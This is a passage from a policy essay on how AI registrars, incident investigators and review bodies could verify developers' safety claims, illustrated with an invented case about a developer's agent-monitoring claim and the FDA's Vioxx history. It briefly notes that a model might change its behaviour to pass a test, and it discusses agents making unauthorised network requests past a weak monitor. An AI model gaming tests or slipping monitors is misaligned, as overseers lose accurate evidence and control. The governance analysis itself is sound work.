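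A body that investigates AI incidents could be much smaller. With invented figures, ten permanent specialists at $1 million each per year and five major investigations a year, each using $2 million of computing, would cost $20 million annually, before offices and administration. For large cases, the body could call up outside experts whose contracts and conflict-of-interest checks had been completed in advance. Between cases, the permanent staff could analyse near misses and practise on old logs.

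Investigations may also take too long. The NTSB published its final report on the Washington collision 384 days after the accident, and an AI developer could release several new models in that time. METR and Redwood published their report 44 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. But the NTSB issued urgent recommendations to restrict helicopters near the airport in March 2025, less than six weeks after the collision. An AI investigator could likewise warn other developers about a failure within days and take longer to determine its causes.

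Compulsory investigations might also make developers less open than OpenAI was when it invited METR back. A company that expects a subpoena may send every document through its lawyers and answer only what the law requires. Voluntary access could continue for minor incidents, while investigators could use compulsory powers for incidents that spread beyond the developer or cause serious harm. Under this arrangement, OpenAI could still have invited METR in July, and a government investigator could have examined the periods and questions the invitation left out.

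## Passing records to the reviewer and acting on its findings

OpenAI's outside investigators could study only the transcripts the company gave them, and they discovered late how many were missing. A reviewer separate from the registrar can have the same problem getting records from a public office. The earlier comparison of one body with two covered findings lost in the handover, but records can also be lost before the reviewer sees them. A law that creates two bodies must specify how records pass between them and who must act on a finding.

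### One number and the whole file

A reviewer has to know which deployment a document concerns. If the registration, safety case, test reports, incident reports, findings and appeals all carry the same deployment number, a clerk can collect the full history with one search.

California's incident reports do not have to include a number identifying the model. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a report to give the date of the incident, the reasons it counts as critical, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could meet these requirements without naming the model version. The Office of Emergency Services could add a field for the number, but California keeps no register of models, so the office would have to issue the numbers itself.

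The reviewer also needs a legal right to the whole file, including earlier versions of the entry, the registrar's questions and the developer's replies. If the registrar chooses what to send, it can leave out a warning that its own staff overlooked. Even if developers sent each filing to both bodies, the registrar would still have to hand over its correspondence.

Confidentiality rules can keep records from the reviewer. SB 53 lets only staff with "a specific need to know" see reports about internal use. That reduces the risk of leaks, but a registrar could cite it to withhold the reports from a reviewer at another organisation. The law could prevent this by stating that a reviewer with an open case always has such a need.

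### Which reports should open a review

California's approach takes its slogan, "trust but verify", from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). In *Trust but Verify* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain that regulating AI too early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence, and public bodies check the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues say that how California sorts incident reports is one of the early choices that will shape its oversight for years. They also want the state to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents and to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models.

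Verification is still weak. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee observed in its analysis that SB 53 set no particular standards for disclosures. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law left verification to journalists, whistleblowers and an Attorney General acting on suspicion. California has since passed its two laws on auditors, but developers can still decline to hire an auditor.

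Some people who notice a false claim also have little protection from retaliation. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators who report a danger or help a government investigation. CalMatters reports that the November proposals would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

Automatic triggers would make reviews depend less on luck and on an official's willingness to annoy a developer. A registry could open a review whenever:

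- an incident contradicts a filing, for example because an agent reached the internet when its entry said it could not
- the fingerprint of the weights in a test report does not match the registered version
- further training passes a limit the developer set for itself
- a required filing is more than 30 days late
- the entry comes up in the random sample

A clerk can recognise each of these events without deciding whether an incident is "critical", a word that is hard to define. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the government had not settled which incidents companies must report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

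Triggers will also catch trivial mistakes, so the first step should be a short check. Suppose a review body has ten specialists who each work 40 weeks a year on cases. A full review takes 20 specialist-weeks and a short check takes one. If 60 cases arrive, the body can complete 17 full reviews and 43 short checks, using 383 of its 400 specialist-weeks, so it has to turn away most cases after the short check.

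Staff could choose the 17 by asking whether the danger is continuing and whether the case casts doubt on a claim that others rely on. A harmless incident might deserve a full review if it shows that Dunmore's monitoring does not work, while a more damaging one might need only a short check if Dunmore has already contained it and the cause is clear. The body should write down why it closed each of the other 43, so that an auditor can reopen a sample.

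From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report to the legislature each year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A report limited to reviewed incidents would not reveal a backlog, so the office could also include how many reports it received, how many it had not yet examined and how long the oldest of these had waited.

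The field is so small that the same people may help design the sorting, carry it out and supply the reports. Of the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency Services, Tino Cuéllar at Anthropic and Dean Ball, an adviser, at OpenAI. Singer and colleagues disclose these moves, which came after the three had finished their work on it. The office would still need a rule to keep its staff off cases that involve a recent employer or close colleague.

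### Deadlines that do not reward delay

A deadline protects developers from a slow reviewer, but its effect depends on what happens when the reviewer misses it. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework in which CAISI, the federal evaluation centre, would have to test models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if it ran out of time. If CAISI could finish 12 evaluations a year and developers released 20 models, eight would be released untested. Someone who wanted weaker oversight could therefore achieve it just by cutting CAISI's budget.

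The opposite rule, that nothing can go ahead until the reviewer finishes, would let an understaffed office delay a useful model indefinitely. As a compromise, the reviewer could extend the deadline once, with published reasons, and only a limited release would be allowed in the meantime. Time the reviewer spends waiting for documents shouldn't count toward the deadline, because otherwise Dunmore could use up the review period by answering slowly.

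Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer publish how long it took to build a system and how long an independent team took to check it. They do not treat any ratio of these times as safe. They worry about "review debt", which builds up when a developer starts on the next generation before the problems found in the last one are resolved. Each developer would therefore commit in advance to the work reviewers must finish before it takes its next major step. Outsiders could use the two times to judge whether a review body needs more staff, as long as someone other than the developer measures them.

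### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Safety cases contain commercial secrets, and Buhl and colleagues say a review body must be able to store these documents securely. If an appendix contains dangerous test results, the registrar can keep only its digital fingerprint, which would expose any later change. The appendix can stay with the reviewer or in a secure room at the developer's office.

Dunmore could mark passages as secret and give a reason for each. The reviewer would still read them, and an independent judge would settle disputes about publication. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a useful limit: secrecy may cover a record's contents but never its existence. They would publish the reason for withholding something and how long it will stay secret. They would also keep the names of employees who challenged a decision out of the public summary. The review body should log everyone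 who opens a file, since its own staff could leak it.

### How a reviewer tests a safety case

Under the approach Buhl and colleagues describe, a reviewer assumes that a system is unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons to think it is safe. The reviewer of Osprey 2 would start with the scope, the conditions under which Dunmore's argument is supposed to hold. The outline Dunmore copied allows for a year of improvements from better prompts and software tools. The reviewer has to ask whether that allowance is reasonable and whether staff are using the model as the document describes.

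The reviewer next checks the objective, a limit of one in ten million a year. Because Dunmore set this limit, the reviewer has to judge whether it is strict enough. The reviewer could have taken a regulator's limit as given.

The reviewer then examines the argument. Dunmore breaks its conclusion into smaller claims, for example that Osprey 2 cannot help a novice make a dangerous virus or break into a power company's network. The reviewer asks whether the conclusion would follow if all these claims were true. It would not if Osprey 2 could cause a disaster in a way the claims don't cover.

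Finally, the reviewer examines the evidence for each claim and repeats some of the tests. No ordinary test could establish Dunmore's figure of one in ten million a year. By a statistical rule of thumb, after n years without an event, one can be 95 per cent confident that the yearly chance is below about 3/n. Dunmore would therefore need 30 million years without a disaster to support its figure this way. It has to rely instead on reasoning about how a disaster could happen, and the reviewer has to judge that reasoning.

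This will become harder as models improve. Dunmore argues that Osprey 2 is incapable of serious harm, but that argument may not hold for a more capable model. The developer would then have to argue that safeguards contain the model, that it reliably avoids causing harm even though it could, or that other trusted AI systems have judged it safe. Buhl and colleagues find no well-established methods for supporting any of these arguments. They also warn that a model might change its behaviour to pass a test.

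Reviewers make mistakes too. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case relied on a general belief that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. BAE had left many hazards unresolved, and QinetiQ had supported the safety case without checking it properly.

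Buhl and colleagues cite this inquiry as evidence that errors and confirmation bias can ruin a safety case if nobody capable reviews it. They suggest that a third party could write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, so that the reviewer reads more than the developer's side. They also recommend an appeals process or regular audits for the review body. Audits are the more important check on a reviewer who approves too much, because developers do not appeal against lenient findings. The body could also publish its guidance and explain individual decisions, which matters because outsiders may never see the full safety case. A new body could begin by giving advice and gain the power to decide once its staff had enough practice.

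### What a finding can do

| Effect of a finding | Who has to act | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a judgement | Nobody | The METR and Redwood report on the Hugging Face attack | Customers and officials ignore it |
| Obliges a regulator to answer | The regulator | US aviation safety recommendations to the transportation secretary | The regulator refuses, or accepts and does nothing |
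| Triggers a penalty | An enforcement office or court | California's fines for false statements about compliance | The developer treats the fine as a cost |
| Stops a deployment | The developer, under an order | The European Commission's power to withdraw a model | The order comes too late, or the reviewer was wrong |

The more serious the effect of a finding, the stronger the evidence for it should be. A reviewer can publish a doubt about Osprey 2 after one odd test result, as long as it explains the uncertainty, but a fine needs proof that would hold up in court. According to National Law Review's summary, in California the statement must also be "materially false", so a small error would not be enough.

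An emergency stop is an exception, because waiting for proof could defeat its purpose. The official who orders one should have to justify it within days or let it lapse. According to CalMatters, California's proposed shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) adds that companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models. An order to stop would achieve little if Dunmore did not know how to shut down every running copy.

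A halt can also cost a developer far more than a fine. Suppose Osprey 2 brings in $200 million a year. A 30-day halt would cost Dunmore about $16 million in sales, or 16 times California's maximum fine for one violation. Dunmore would fight a halt much harder than a fine, so a law that allows halts needs a fast appeal.

When the reviewer makes a finding, the registrar should at least update the register. California's registered auditors will have 90 days to report a change that makes their published details inaccurate, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. That may be quick enough for an auditor's list of services, but a false safety claim needs a faster response because people may be relying on it every day. The registrar could attach a notice within two working days of a finding and make the final correction after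 any appeal. It should keep the old claim visible, with its dates.

### A body that can only publish

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to say in public who inside the company can stop a system, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. An independent body would judge the answers. To pass, an answer must contain a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and either a stop that somebody has used or tested or an admission that the developer has never used or tested one.

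The review body would have five to seven members on fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. Developers and investors would pay into a pool to fund it, and none could contribute more than 20 per cent of the total. The body would show each company the judgement on it before publication and print the company's reply unchanged. It would update its judgements every six months and dissolve after two years if nobody took part. It would not inspect models or certify that they were safe.

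The model for this is Sweden's Council on Legislation, a group of senior judges who comment publicly on bills before parliament votes. They cannot stop a bill, but the public can see when the government ignores their comments. Rosenbacke and colleagues chose a small first step so that one company could publish its answers without waiting for rivals or a new law.

Their separate proposal for supervisors is much stronger. A team inside each developer, paid from the pool, could halt large training runs, releases of very capable models, and agents working outside a test environment. These powers would come first from a contract and later from a statute. They note that Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers and had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years, yet never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

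The two proposals are not fully consistent about the review body's role. The body is supposed only to publish, but under the plan for supervisors it also receives their unresolved concerns and is the only body that can extend an emergency stop. If it took on that role, it would need technical staff, liability insurance and an appeals process, none of which is in the outline. Three of the four researchers disclose that they also work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

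Publishing the body's judgements would put pressure on Dunmore only if somebody acted on them. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that if customers, insurers and investors ignore them, the first company to take part pays for better governance and gets nothing in return. The body could report that Dunmore had named nobody with the power to stop the June training, but it would never see the model, so it could not discover that Dunmore had misreported a test. It would be useful alongside a reviewer with access to the model, but a poor substitute for one.

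### Vioxx and the office that could only advise

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a reviewer with plenty of evidence but little authority. The drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after a trial showed that long-term use raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. About 20 million Americans had taken it since the FDA approved it in 1999.

Inside the FDA, the Office of New Drugs approved medicines and decided whether to restrict them later. The Office of Drug Safety studied reports of harm and advised the Office of New Drugs, which could disregard the advice. In 2000 Merck gave the FDA the results of a trial in which patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than patients on an older painkiller. This information was not added to the drug's label until April 2002. The FDA could not dictate the label's wording, so it had to negotiate with Merck.

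David Graham, a scientist in the Office of Drug Safety, told a Senate committee in November 2004 that the office that approved drugs had a conflict of interest, because its staff might have to admit they had been wrong to approve a drug in order to restrict it. He estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 additional heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths. His superiors disputed his account.

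The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, to examine the whole system. Its report, *The Future of Drug Safety* (2006), described tension between the two offices and said their authority was unequal. It recommended that they share authority over safety decisions after approval, and that safety staff join the team reviewing each new drug. It also recommended that the FDA's commissioner serve a fixed six-year term, and that Congress let the agency demand further studies, impose label changes and fine companies that refused.

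Reformers disagreed about whether this went far enough. Senators Charles Grassley and Christopher Dodd wanted a new centre within the FDA, with its own director, to oversee drugs already on sale. They shared Graham's concern that officials would defend their earlier approvals. The Institute of Medicine preferred to keep oversight before and after approval together, because a drug's risks must be weighed against its benefits and the staff who reviewed the original trials know both well. A split could also have widened the rift between those staff and the people monitoring drugs already on sale.

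In September 2007, Congress passed a law that followed the Institute's recommendations on powers but did not create the new centre. The FDA can now require studies after approval and impose fines. If the FDA wants a new warning on a drug's label, the company has 30 days to propose wording or object. Discussions normally last no more than another 30 days, and the FDA can then order the change. The balance between the offices changed more slowly. They signed an agreement in 2009 to manage serious safety problems together, but the Government Accountability Office found that year that the FDA had not set a date for giving the safety office the additional responsibilities it had planned.

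A separate centre alone would not have fixed the Vioxx label, because without the power to order a warning, its director would also have had to negotiate with Merck. But the new powers do not resolve Graham's objection, since the officials who use them may still be judging their own earlier decisions.

The official who allowed Osprey 2's release would face the same conflict after the August incident. Sharing authority with the investigator would help only if the law set out what happens when the two disagree. For example, the investigator's recommended restriction could take effect after ten days unless the official rejected it in writing, with reasons that an appeal panel could examine.

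### A false claim from filing to correction

In this invented case, a registrar and a separate review body have worked under one statute since 2027. In March 2028, Dunmore registers an internal deployment of a new model, Osprey 3, with up to 500 agents. In its safety case, Dunmore claims that a monitoring system stops at least 95 per cent of unauthorised network requests. It attaches a test report, but the test used an earlier version of the model.

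| Date in 2028 | What happens | How the case could stall | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Dunmore registers deployment P-3318 and starts using it | Dunmore never registers it | A cloud provider's invoices, or an incident report with no matching entry |
| 8 March | The registrar's software finds that the fingerprints do not match, opens a review and sends the reviewer the whole file | A clerk asks Dunmore for a better report and closes the query | A log of triggers that clerks cannot delete |
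| 10 March | The reviewer asks for the original test logs | Dunmore says they are trade secrets | A list of requests, with the date and reason for each refusal |
| 24 March | Dunmore delivers the logs | No testers are free | A public count of days since the file was complete |
| 21 April | Testers make 200 unauthorised requests, and the monitor stops 142 | The head of the review body shelves the result | Test results that staff enter before anyone drafts a finding |
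| 28 April | Dunmore receives a draft finding and has 14 days to reply | The two sides negotiate the wording for months | Dated drafts, open to the review body's auditor |
| 15 May | The reviewer finds the claim false, and the registrar attaches a notice two days later | The registrar leaves the entry alone | A numbered finding with no matching notice |
| 22 May | The regulator limits Dunmore to 50 agents until the monitor passes a new test | The regulator does not answer | A public list of unanswered findings |
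| 26 May | Dunmore appeals, and the limit stays in force | Dunmore wins a suspension of the limit and then delays the hearing | The appeal panel's calendar, with the date of any suspension |
| 10 July | The panel decides within its 45-day limit | The panel misses the deadline | The same calendar |
| 12 July | The registrar corrects the entry and tells every office that received the original | Another state's office keeps the false claim | A receipt from each office |

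The monitor stopped 71 per cent of the testers' 200 requests, with a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. This leaves little doubt that the claim was false, so the panel upholds that finding. But it removes a sentence accusing Dunmore of knowing the claim was false, because internal messages show that an engineer attached the wrong report by mistake. The corrected entry gives the original claim, the measured rate, the panel's decision and the date of each. The regulator fines Dunmore for carelessness rather than deceit.

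The process in this case took 128 days, even though everyone met their deadlines. For the first 77 days, Dunmore could run all 500 agents behind a monitor that was much weaker than Dunmore had claimed. If the agents had made ten unauthorised requests a day, about 223 would have got through in that time, compared with about 39 if the claim had been true.

The law could instead impose the 50-agent limit as soon as fingerprints fail to match, which in Dunmore's case was 8 March. If the number of requests fell in proportion to the number of agents, only about 28 would have got through by 22 May. Some developers would face the limit because of a clerical error, but unlike Dunmore, they would have the right report and could lift the limit the same day by filing it.
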